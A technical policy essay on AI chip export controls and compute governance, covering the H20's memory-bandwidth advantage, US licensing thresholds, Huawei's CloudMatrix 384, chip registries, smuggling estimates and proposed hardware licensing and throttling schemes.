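The October 2023 rule no longer counted link speed, so Nvidia designed its next chip for China around the arithmetic thresholds. The H20 performs 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, about 15 percent of the H100's speed, which gives it a TPP of 296 × 8 = 2,368. But *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) lists 4.0 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 96 GB of memory for the H20, compared with 3.35 TB/s and 80 GB for the H100. The H20 also has the H100's full 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth. As a result, it can write an answer for a single user slightly faster than the H100, which the same rule kept out of China.

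### An upper limit on tokens per second

The roofline model, in which the slower of memory and arithmetic sets the pace, gives an upper limit on decode speed:

tokens per second ≤ min(memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token, FLOP/s ÷ operations per token)

For each token, a chip running a model with 70 billion one-byte weights reads 70 GB and performs 140 billion operations, two per weight. This ignores the cache, the store of intermediate results for earlier tokens. The H20's memory delivers 4,000 GB per second, enough for 4,000 ÷ 70 = 57 tokens per second. Its arithmetic units could handle about 2,100, so they sit idle most of the time, waiting for data. The H100's memory limits it to 48 tokens per second, while its arithmetic units could handle about 14,100.

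When the chip serves 10 users in a batch, they share each reading of the weights, so it reads 7 GB per token instead of 70. The arithmetic per token stays the same, so total output grows with the number of users until the chip reaches its arithmetic limit, at 37 users on the H20 and 295 on the H100.

| Users in the batch | H20, tokens/s per user | H20, total | H100, tokens/s per user | H100, total |
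|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 57 | 48 | 48 |
| 37 | 57 | 2,100 | 48 | 1,800 |
| 100 | 21 | 2,100 | 48 | 4,800 |
| 295 | 7 | 2,100 | 48 | 14,100 |

The arithmetic limit reduced the number of users one H20 could serve at full speed, but it did not slow the chip when it served only one user. An operator could make up the lost capacity by buying about seven H20s in place of each H100.

A cap on a whole cluster has the same weakness. Under Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, this model could produce at most about 700 million tokens per second in total, but each stream could run as fast as the memory allowed. Measured in 8-bit operations, the cap would permit about 50,000 H100s or 340,000 H20s, and the H20s would have eight times the total memory bandwidth. That might be acceptable to a regulator who wants to limit how many copies of an AI can work at once, but limiting how fast one copy can reason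 would also require a limit on memory.

### Adding the cache

Batching can't share the work of reading each user's cache. With b users, the time to produce one more token for each of them is:

time per step ≥ max((W + b × K) ÷ B, b × N ÷ F)

W is the size of the weights in bytes, K is the size of one user's cache, B is the memory bandwidth, N is the number of operations per token, and F is the arithmetic speed in FLOP/s.

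Suppose the model has the same layout as Meta's Llama 3 70B and stores each cached value in one byte. The cache then takes about 164 kilobytes per token, or 1.34 GB for a conversation of 8,192 tokens. Reading it slows a single user by only about 2 percent on either chip, but the effect on large batches is much greater. Even with unlimited memory capacity, the H100 could read at most 2,500 such caches per second, so its total output would stay far below the 14,100 tokens per second that its arithmetic allows. The H20 loses much less. Its arithmetic limit falls from 2,100 tokens per second to 1,800, because working with the cache adds about 21 billion operations per token.

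The caches also have to fit in memory. After loading the weights, an H100 has 10 GB left, enough for 7 of these conversations, and an H20 has room for 19. A server with eight H100s sharing one copy of the weights could hold about 420 conversations and produce at most 2,200 tokens per second per chip. Eight H20s would reach their limit of 1,800 per chip with about 80 conversations. The H100s would therefore produce only about 20 percent more per chip, despite being nearly seven times as fast at arithmetic. This calculation ignores delays on the links and the memory software needs for other purposes.

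The gap widens again when conversations are shorter or the model has a more compact cache. DeepSeek's V3 models compress their caches to about 70 kilobytes per token, according to Liu, even though they have almost ten times as many weights as the model in this example.

Tests of the H100 and H200 show how much memory matters, because the two chips have the same arithmetic speed. The H200 has 43 percent more memory bandwidth and 141 GB of memory. In SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B — H100 vs H200*, at 38 tokens per second per user, the H100 produced 1,848 tokens per second in total and the H200 produced 3,310, or 79 percent more. At 58 tokens per second per user, the H200 produced 115 percent more. Both gains are larger than the increase in bandwidth, presumably because the extra capacity allowed larger batches.

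### Measured speeds of the H20

The think tank IFP wrote in April 2025 that the H20 was 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference, citing a November 2023 analysis by SemiAnalysis. The H20 has 19 percent more memory bandwidth, so the figure probably came from the specifications and applies only when memory is the bottleneck. BestHub describes a small direct test with Llama 2 13B and batches of 16, in which the H20 was 1.1 times as fast as the H100 on average but took longer to produce the first token, because prefill depends on arithmetic. The test is poorly documented, but its result is close to what the formula predicts.

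The H100 has the advantage in larger deployments. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company Ant Group runs DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture as V3, on H20s. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) gives results for V3 on H100s. Both deployments used eight-chip servers and prompts of about 4,000 tokens.

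| Phase | H20 server, tokens/s | H100 server, tokens/s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 16,500 | 50,300 | 3.0 |
| Decode | 5,700 | 17,400 | 3.0 |

The comparison is rough because the H100 test spread decode over 72 chips and the H20 test over 16, and because the H100 decode figure partly simulates a technique for predicting extra tokens. The H100's lead in prefill was only threefold, which is still surprising because prefill should reflect the nearly sevenfold difference in arithmetic speed. At two operations per active weight, the H20s used about half of their peak arithmetic speed and the H100s only about a quarter. A slower chip is easier to keep busy, so a cut in peak speed may slow an operator's work by less than the size of the cut suggests.

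Ant Group's results also show when the H20's arithmetic speed becomes the bottleneck. One chip produced 675 tokens per second with 32 users and 714 with 48, so 50 percent more users raised output by only 6 percent. Zhang and colleagues then had the model guess more tokens ahead before checking them together. This made a single stream 21 percent faster, because the chip had spare arithmetic capacity. With 32 users, it reduced output by 18 percent, because wrong guesses used up capacity that the chip needed for other users.

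LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) gives the clearest evidence on single streams. A server with eight H20s (the version with 141 GB of memory per chip) ran a model with 1.6 trillion weights and generated up to 271 tokens per second for one user. The best reported speed on Nvidia's much newer B300 was 384 tokens per second, or 1.42 times as fast, although the B300 has about 46 times the peak arithmetic speed for the number formats used and 1.67 times the memory bandwidth. The two tests used different software, which could explain some of the gap in speed. The H20 server also gave up a lot of capacity to reach this speed, leaving room for only one conversation of a million tokens.

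Eight chips can serve one stream faster than one chip can because each reads only its share of the weights. A limit on each chip's memory bandwidth therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on a stream's speed. With more chips, the links between them eventually become the bottleneck. For a V3-type model split across 16 H20s, Liu calculates a minimum of 4.9 milliseconds per token for one user. Delays in exchanging data between chips account for 4.0 of those milliseconds, so adding more chips would not help.

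Actual speeds can also fall well short of the memory limit. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models with 7 to 8 billion weights serving one user. Nvidia's small L4 chip reached 81 percent of its peak memory bandwidth, but the H100 reached only 27 percent. A modest cap on the H100's bandwidth might therefore slow such models less than the formula suggests.

### Whether large batches still wait for memory

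An arithmetic cap slows decode only when batches are large enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. Studies disagree about how often that happens, partly because they examine different models. *LIMINAL* (2025) concludes that arithmetic is rarely the bottleneck in decode and estimates that small batches use at most 1 percent of the available arithmetic capacity. Large batches may not change this because, as *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) explains, they increase the operations per byte in the feed-forward layers but not in the attention layers, which read the caches.

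*Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) finds, by contrast, that two changes together bring decode much closer to the arithmetic limit in models like DeepSeek's. Their compressed form of attention performs over a hundred times as many operations per byte as the conventional form. Spreading the experts over many chips also lets an operator collect enough tokens for each expert to make good use of its weights.

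Liu's calculations suggest that either memory or arithmetic can limit the same model on the same H20s, depending on how the operator divides the work. In one layout, each of the 16 chips stores a full copy of every user's cache. With 8,000-token conversations, the chips run out of memory at about 70 users, well before they reach the arithmetic limit. In the other layout, each chip stores the caches of only some users, which raises the memory limit to about 640 users. Arithmetic would then become the limit first, at around 390 users, or 24 per chip. These figures are theoretical, but Ant Group used the second layout and found its chips limited by arithmetic at 32 users each.

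An operator can also combine chips with different weaknesses. *MegaScale-Infer* (2025) describes a system that runs attention on H20s, which have fast memory, and the experts on Nvidia's L40S, where arithmetic is cheap. The system batches tokens from several attention chips so that the experts have enough work to use that arithmetic. If a regulator limited arithmetic on some chips and memory on others, operators could assign each kind of chip the work that its limit affects least.

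Arithmetic caps matter less for decode on newer hardware. Patel and Singh note that Nvidia increased arithmetic speed more than memory bandwidth from the A100 to the H100, so programs need more operations per byte before arithmetic limits their speed.

### US controls turn to memory

In April 2025, IFP urged the US government to stop Nvidia from delivering about 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered for $16 billion. It argued that the controls were written when inference mattered less. By 2025, AI companies were using inference to generate training data, to train models by reinforcement learning and to let models reason for longer before answering.

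The controls covered high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind used in AI chips, when a company sold it separately, but not when it came packaged with a processor. IFP proposed either closing this gap or adding memory bandwidth to the measures that determine whether a chip needs a licence.

The government had already told Nvidia on 9 April that it would need a licence to export to China any chip that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", according to Nvidia's securities filing. The government's reason, according to the filing, was the risk that China would use the chips in a supercomputer. Fortune (2025) reported that the controls also covered AMD's MI308 and that Nvidia expected a charge of $5.5 billion.

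Slow arithmetic alone no longer exempted a chip from the licence requirement. To get below the new limit, Nvidia would have had to slow the memory and links, which would also have slowed the output to each user. A chip with half the H20's memory bandwidth could run the 70-billion-weight model at no more than 29 tokens per second for one user. When Ma and colleagues at Princeton simulated an A100 with its memory running at an eighth of its normal clock speed, decode speed fell by 68 percent.

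The restriction did not last. In late July the government signalled that it might allow H20 sales as part of a trade truce with China, according to Fortune (2025). China then alleged that the H20 might contain a backdoor.

### The January 2026 thresholds

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell the H200 and MI325X to China if the US government received a 25 percent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. The Bureau now considers applications case by case, rather than presuming refusal, if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" is below 6,500 GB/s. AI chips store weights and caches mainly in DRAM.

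The table compares three chips with the thresholds. The specifications for the H200 and MI325X come from Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. The last two columns give the results of the formula without a cache for the 70-billion-weight model. These figures don't account for whether the caches would fit in memory, and those for large batches are based on 8-bit arithmetic at the speed the TPP implies.

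| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Tokens/s, one user | Tokens/s, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s | 57 | 2,100 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | 69 | 14,100 |
| MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 GB/s | 86 | 18,600 |
| Threshold | 21,000 | 6,500 GB/s | 93 | 18,800 |

The Bureau had adopted memory bandwidth as a measure but set the threshold well above the H20's bandwidth. The H200 exceeds the H20 in both TPP and memory bandwidth, and the government had stopped H20 sales only nine months earlier. A 25 percent US tariff on some imported chips also uses both measures, according to EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*.

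The rule's definition of memory bandwidth counts DRAM both inside and outside the chip's package, so a maker can't avoid the threshold by moving some of the memory elsewhere on the board. Any DRAM traffic that the rule doesn't count as memory bandwidth must count as interconnect bandwidth, which exporters also have to report. But the definition leaves out SRAM, the memory built into the processor. Some new accelerators use large amounts of SRAM to speed up decode, as *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* notes. Such a chip could generate tokens very quickly while staying below the DRAM threshold.

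To qualify for case-by-case review, the exporter must also have an independent US laboratory test at least a sample of the chips in every shipment. The laboratory must confirm that their TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity do not exceed the figures in the application. This is stricter than the 2022 rule, which relied on the manufacturer's claimed speed. But the Bureau of Industry and Security does not require the laboratory to check whether an owner could raise those speeds later. The CMP 170HX, for example, would have passed a test of its arithmetic speed in 2021, five years before hackers unlocked it.

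Another condition caps the total TPP of a given model exported to China at half the total shipped to customers in the United States. The cap is measured in arithmetic speed, but because it applies to each model separately, it also limits the number of chips exported and therefore their total memory bandwidth.

### Sales by late 2026

By 11 May 2026 the Bureau had approved 879,868 H200 and MI325X chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). But Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) described shipments in July as negligible, with both Washington and Beijing scrutinising the trade.

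Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported on 18 November that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H100-generation chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them. The same week, the US government moved to block Chinese companies from using the latest chips remotely. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions.

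None of these decisions slowed the H20s that Nvidia had already delivered. IFP put the number in China at roughly a million in April 2025, and LMSYS described the chip as still widely deployed in August 2026.

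## Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, many slower chips in place of a few fast ones

A buyer of H20s could make up for their slow arithmetic by buying more of them. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, built a system on that principle. Its CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, links 384 of the company's Ascend 910C chips so closely that they can all work on one model. The Ascend has no throttle, but it is slower than Nvidia's best chips, largely because US export controls keep Huawei from using the most advanced manufacturing. The effect resembles a legal cap on each chip's speed, so the system shows how far an operator can overcome such a cap by adding chips.

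### CloudMatrix and Nvidia's rack

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that fills 16 racks, 12 with chips and four with the switches that connect them. Every chip can exchange data with every other at almost the same speed. Moving data between servers instead of within one reduces bandwidth by less than 3 percent and adds less than a microsecond of delay.

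Nvidia's nearest equivalent is the GB200 NVL72, a single rack with 72 GPUs. The figures in the table come from *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* in Tom's Hardware, and the arithmetic speeds are for 16-bit numbers.

| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| Arithmetic speed per chip | 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 0.78 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 0.3 |
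| Total arithmetic speed | 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s | 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s | 1.7 |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 8.0 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s | 0.4 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 576 TB/s | 1,229 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Link speed per chip, each direction | 900 GB/s | 350 GB/s | 0.4 |
| Power for the whole system | 145 kW | 559 kW | 3.9 |

Huawei's system is faster in total but uses 2.3 times as much power for the same amount of arithmetic. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) consider this a minor drawback in China, which has plenty of electricity but too few advanced chips.

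To reach Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, an operator would need about 40,000 Nvidia GPUs drawing 81 megawatts (MW), or 128,000 Ascends drawing 186 MW. Huawei said in September 2026 that more than 1,000 systems of linked 910C chips were in use, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each system has 384 chips, their combined speed is three times the cap, though the systems presumably belong to many operators.

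### The price of ten times the chips

The total speed of an operator's chips is:

fleet rate = number of chips × cap per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the capped speed that the chips reach in practice. A throttle on each chip sets only the cap, and the operator can still change the number of chips and their utilisation.

Suppose an operator has 10,000 Nvidia chips and a throttle cuts each one to a tenth of its speed. At the same utilisation, the operator would need another 90,000 throttled chips to restore the fleet's original total speed. They would cost $3.6 billion at $40,000 each, roughly the price the research group Epoch AI uses for Nvidia's B300. Servers, links and buildings would add to that.

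Each GPU in the GB200 rack accounts for about 2 kW of the system's power, so the original fleet needs about 20 MW. The larger fleet would need 200 MW if the throttled chips drew as much power as before. The extra electricity would cost about $88 million a year at $56 per megawatt-hour, which Tom's Hardware gives as the 2025 price in some regions of China. A throttle that lowered the clock speed would reduce that cost. Either way, the chips cost far more than the electricity, although an operator on a crowded grid might struggle to get 200 MW at any price.

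If the throttle limits only arithmetic, the operator may need far fewer than ten times the chips. Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on CloudMatrix and measured 6,688 tokens per second per chip in prefill and 1,943 in decode. The model uses 37 billion weights per token, at two operations each, so the chips reached about 33 percent of their peak 8-bit speed in prefill and 10 percent in decode. They probably had arithmetic speed to spare, especially in decode.

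Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows roughly what a large fleet of slower chips costs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, company disclosures and other evidence to estimate that the site can perform 1.6 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second. The site uses Ascend 910B and 910C chips, needs 170 MW for its computers and cost $6.4 billion. With 8-bit numbers, it exceeds Aguirre's cap by 60 percent, and a site just large enough to reach the cap would cost about $4 billion. A large company or a government could supply the money and power for a site of that size.

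A speed cap on each chip limits a fleet's total speed only if something else limits the number of chips. The performance-density test in the US export rules lets buyers have as many permitted chips as they like, but the supply of Huawei's chips might limit the number. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips with about seven times the rated speed. Huawei's output would therefore provide less than 4 percent as much computing speed as Nvidia's. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, and Chinese factories can supply enough of it for only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips.

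### Many copies or one fast model

An operator with slower chips can fully restore its total output by adding more of them. Separate copies of a model don't need to communicate, so ten times as many copies at a tenth of the speed produce just as many tokens. The operator can then serve ten times as many customers slowly, or run many AI agents on separate tasks.

Restoring the speed of a single copy is harder, because the operator has to split the model across more chips:

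time per token ≈ w ÷ n + d

Here w is the time one chip would need to do all the work, n is the number of chips, and d is the delay from exchanging data between them. Adding chips reduces only the first term and tends to increase d.

In Liu's calculation for 16 H20s, each token takes 4.9 milliseconds, 4.0 of delay and 0.9 of work, so one user gets about 200 tokens per second. If a throttle made the chips ten times slower without slowing the links, each token would take 13 milliseconds and the speed would fall to 77 tokens per second. Using 160 throttled chips would bring the speed back to 200 only if the delay stayed the same. If the delay doubled, the speed would be 112 tokens per second.

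Huawei therefore put much of its effort into reducing the delay. Zuo and colleagues spread DeepSeek-R1 over 160 chips for decode. Each Ascend chip has two processor dies, and each die held one expert. The dies wrote data directly into each other's memory, which avoided the slow start-up of the circuit that normally copies it.

Each chip produced 1,943 tokens per second when every user received at least 20 tokens per second (one every 50 milliseconds). When Zuo and colleagues raised that minimum to 67 tokens per second (one every 15 milliseconds), output fell 72 percent, to 538 tokens per second per chip. DeepSeek's own H800s averaged 1,850 tokens per second per chip in decode, so the Ascends in Huawei's test matched their output per chip at the lower minimum speed.

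Training has gone less well. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from the company's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI blames Huawei's immature software, which adding more chips does not fix.

Larger systems also have weaker links between distant chips. Huawei planned to ship a system with up to 8,192 chips in late 2026. Epoch AI explains that Huawei cannot give every pair of chips a full-speed connection at that size, so distant chips must share links that may become congested. Huawei has not published measurements of how much this slows a single model.

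### Fast links only within an approved group

Since fast links allow many slow chips to act as one fast machine, some researchers propose restricting the links. O'Gara and colleagues describe a "fixed set", an idea from a 2024 report by Kulp and others at RAND. In a fixed set, each chip can communicate at high speed only with the other chips in a predefined group, or pod, and very slowly with anything outside it. The chips check for altered firmware or extra members and stop working if they find any. Aguirre suggests a similar measure, a hardware-enforced list of permitted connections.

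O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap that limits how many other chips each chip can connect to but does not fix which ones. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any chip that tries to connect. Only a regulator or another trusted body can change the cap.

Either design needs a component that can count the chips working together. Network cards and switches detect only their direct neighbours. Management software monitors the whole cluster, but the owner may be able to tamper with it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all the data that leaves a chip and giving the keys only to approved partners. The H100 can already encrypt its traffic with the host computer, but encrypting its NVLink traffic would probably require extra circuits. Chips in large clusters also fail fairly often, so a fixed set needs a secure way to replace them.

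An attacker might need to alter only a few chips. In training, separate pods can work on different data and exchange only their combined updates to the model, so the altered chips could carry those updates between pods. A throttle inside each chip is stronger in this respect because the owner has to defeat it on every chip.

The effect of a fixed set would depend on the communication speed it allows outside the pod. Ansari mentions a proposal to limit that speed to less than 1 GB/s, which came out of a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security. At 1 GB/s, the exchanges between V3's experts would take 740 milliseconds per token by Zhao and colleagues' formula, compared with 14.8 over InfiniBand. A model with its experts spread over different pods would then produce little more than one token per second for each user.

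An operator could avoid most of that traffic by giving each pod its own consecutive layers, as owners of unlocked CMP 170HX cards did with links of about 1 GB/s. This would allow a model too large for one pod to run, but the pods would have to work on each token in turn, so adding pods would not speed up a single stream. A fixed set could therefore limit the speed of one model fairly well, but not the fleet rate, because an operator could buy any number of pods.

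The same limit might not stop a large training run. If it applied to each chip separately, a pod of 384 chips could still send 384 GB/s in total, enough to send a 16-bit update for each of V3's 671 billion weights in about 3.5 seconds. Newer training methods also need to exchange updates less often. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. Al Ramiah and colleagues include fixed sets in their plan for pausing AI development. But Ansari notes their warning that such progress makes link restrictions "increasingly questionable" in the long term.

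Ansari's 2026 review rates restrictions on chip-to-chip links as "speculative", the lowest of its four levels of feasibility, meaning nobody has a clear way to build them. It rates limits on cluster size that rely on outside infrastructure higher, as "near-term". The review also finds no quantitative analysis of which bandwidth threshold would prevent frontier training while allowing legitimate scientific computing, so a regulator would have to guess at the most important number in the rule.

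### Counting chips

To limit the combined speed of an operator's chips, a regulator has to know how many the operator has. Ansari describes registries that would give each advanced chip a unique identifier and track it from the factory until its destruction, much as inspectors account for nuclear material. The review rates registries as near-term too. They are practical because fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres in 2023.

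A registry would still miss chips sold before it began and chips from makers that refuse to take part. Tracking finished chips may also be too late. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei bought about $500 million of processor wafers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through another company, Sophgo, despite US sanctions. Samsung's high-bandwidth memory reached China legally, attached to cheap processors, and buyers could then remove the memory for use in other chips.

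The registry's records would also have to stay accurate after chips changed hands. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing capacity. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The width of that interval is about 13 times Aguirre's cap, which is equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100s.

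Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate how many AI chips were smuggled into China. One started with indictments and news reports about diverted or missing chips, which added up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each was likely to sell. The methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI assumed was between 10 and 80 percent.

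An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for the same period. Both estimates build on work by CNAS, which estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

Customs records suggest that the trade is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. But C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, identified only 50 individual diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. It believes its findings almost certainly understate the problem. Location checks built into the chips might reduce the uncertainty.

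The usual unit for these counts, the H100-equivalent, also leaves out memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts calculate H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. An H20 therefore counts as only 0.15 of an H100, even though it can generate an answer for a single user slightly faster. A registry would have to record memory bandwidth as well to show how quickly a fleet could run a model.

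Estimates of smuggled chips also exclude those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Operators outside China can rent Chinese chips too. Huawei planned to offer them cloud access to clusters of its newer Ascend 950 from 30 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). A regulator trying to limit one operator's fleet would therefore need cloud companies' customer records as well as a list of who owns each chip.

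## Chips that need a licence to run at full speed

Like a registry, a licensing scheme could record how many chips an operator has, but it could also slow them, because each chip would regularly need new permission from a regulator to keep working normally. Kulp and others proposed such a scheme, called offline licensing, in a 2024 RAND report. The chip needs no internet connection, since its owner can obtain the permission as a small file and load it. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a minimal version that a chip maker could deliver as a firmware update.

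Petrie's main aim was to enforce export controls. A smuggled chip would soon run out of licences, and a regulator that found chips missing during an inspection could refuse to issue new licences for them. The design switches chips on or off, so it would need some changes to limit their speed.

### Licence, meter and throttle

In the RAND design, as O'Gara and colleagues describe it, a licence is a signed message that allows a chip to do a set amount of work, and a meter counts that work. When the chip has used up its allowance, a throttle slows or stops it until the owner loads another licence. RAND's version would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its computing performance, while Petrie's would stop it from computing at all.

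The throttle could also restrict only one resource, such as memory transfers. The choice of resource matters because an unlicensed H100 that lost 99 percent of its arithmetic speed but kept its memory speed could still decode for a single user as quickly as before.

### Forged, reused and copied licences

Petrie's licence is a short file that contains a licence number, the identity of the chip it is for, and the number of clock cycles it allows. The paper's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last 7.7 days on a chip running at 1.5 GHz.

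Before accepting a licence, the chip checks the regulator's signature, so an owner cannot forge a licence or raise the allowance in a genuine one. It also compares the chip identity in the licence with its own, so an owner cannot use one licence on several chips. Each new licence for a chip has a higher number than the last, and the chip prevents reuse by rejecting any licence whose number is not higher than that of the last one it accepted.

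To enforce the last rule, the chip needs a record that its owner cannot change. Ordinary flash memory is poorly suited to this because an owner may be able to restore an earlier state. Fuses are safer, but Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. A chip that had 100 spare bits and burned one per licence would need each licence to last at least 18 days to run for five years.

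Petrie proposes an alternative that needs no permanent record. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing random data, and the regulator signs that request. An old reply would not match the new request, but the owner would have to contact the regulator after every restart.

In the main design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current licence. Honest operators would therefore want spare licences, but others could hoard them in case the regulator stopped issuing new ones. Petrie suggests that regulators require signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. O'Gara and colleagues suggest giving the chip a secure clock so that licences can expire.

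The regulator's control also depends on the chip maker. In the firmware version, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so anyone who can sign firmware can replace the key or remove the licence check. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, which would help if one regulator's key leaked but not if the maker's firmware-signing key leaked.

Chips already in use would also have to reject their old firmware, which has no licence check. A chip can do this by storing a minimum version number that can only increase, but someone has to raise it on each chip. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment in future export applications if governments cannot compel owners to install it.

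### What the meter should count

Kulp and colleagues list several quantities that a chip could count, and O'Gara and colleagues reproduce the list with the type of work each quantity tracks. The table's last column gives a way an operator could get more AI work out of the same allowance without tampering with the meter.

| Quantity | Work it tracks | How to stretch the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Floating-point operations | High-accuracy matrix multiplication | Switch to integer arithmetic |
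| Integer operations | High-speed matrix multiplication | Switch to floating-point arithmetic |
| Bytes moved to and from memory | Reading weights, intermediate results and training data | Store weights in fewer bits or use larger batches |
| Bytes sent to other GPUs | Training or inference across several chips | Choose a model that fits on fewer chips |
| Bytes sent over the host connection | Saving the model during training, distributed training, loading data | Save the model less often |
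| Energy | How heavily the chip is used | Use numbers with fewer bits |
| Clock cycles | How heavily the chip is used | Lower the clock during decode |

Petrie prefers to measure a chip's use in clock cycles. They closely track how long the chip has been in use, which makes them easy to regulate, and every AI chip can count them. Most chips probably have several clocks, so a chip could compare them to detect tampering. Clock cycles are also precise enough for a scheme that only switches chips on and off.

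Counting clock cycles is a less useful way to limit AI output. Decode usually keeps almost all its speed when an H200 runs at 39 percent of its maximum core clock, so an operator could get more than twice as many tokens from each licence by lowering the clock.

A licence could set separate allowances for several quantities and stop the chip when any one ran out. That would prevent an operator from evading a limit by switching between floating-point and integer arithmetic, for example. O'Gara and colleagues add that several meters would reduce the risk from tampering and let regulators adapt if AI development came to depend on different resources.

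### A quota is not a speed limit

An allowance of clock cycles limits a chip's total work but not its speed. At 1.5 GHz, a chip completes about 1.3 × 10^14 cycles a day. A regulator who wanted to cut the chip's speed to a tenth might issue a daily licence for 1.3 × 10^13 cycles, but the owner could use them all in 2.4 hours by running the chip at full speed.

This would be a serious weakness in a cap on inference speed like Aguirre's. An operator could keep one model running at full speed all day by having ten groups of chips take turns. The operator would have to buy ten times as many chips but would avoid the delays of splitting a model across many slower ones. Alternatively, the operator could run all the chips at once and reach ten times the intended speed for 2.4 hours a day.

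Shorter licences would shorten these bursts. The table covers licences that each allow a tenth of the cycles the chip could complete in the licence period and expire when that period ends.

| Period | Cycles allowed | Time to use them at full speed | Licences per chip over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.3 × 10^13 | 2.4 hours | 1,800 |
| 1 hour | 5.4 × 10^11 | 6 minutes | 44,000 |
| 1 minute | 9.0 × 10^9 | 6 seconds | 2.6 million |
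| 1 second | 1.5 × 10^8 | 0.1 seconds | 158 million |

If a chip burned one fuse bit for each licence, even daily licences would probably need more bits than the chip could spare. If licences each lasted one second, a regulator overseeing a million chips would have to sign a million licences every second.

It would be more practical to write a speed into the licence and have the chip enforce it. Network engineers limit data traffic with a method called a token bucket, which would also work here. The chip adds to its allowance at a steady rate r, up to a maximum of B, and pauses whenever the allowance runs out. In any period of length t:

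work done ≤ B + r × t

Holding a 1.5 GHz chip to a tenth of its speed would require an r of 1.5 × 10^8 cycles per second. If B were 1.5 × 10^6 cycles, the chip could run at full speed for only about a thousandth of a second before it had to pause. A plain quota instead lets the owner use the whole licence in one burst.

A rate limit also requires a clock that the owner cannot alter. If the owner could make the clock run twice as fast, the allowance would grow twice as fast. This clock must be independent of the one that sets the chip's working speed. If the same source drove both, an owner who sped it up would get more work per real second, but the chip would still measure the same number of cycles per second.

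O'Gara and colleagues suggest a real-time clock that corrects for changes in temperature and pressure and responds to suspicious readings, perhaps by deleting the chip's keys. To enforce expiry dates, the clock has to keep time while the chip has no power, so it might need a battery inside a protective enclosure. A rate limit only requires the chip to measure time while it is running, because it doesn't need to add to its allowance while it is off.

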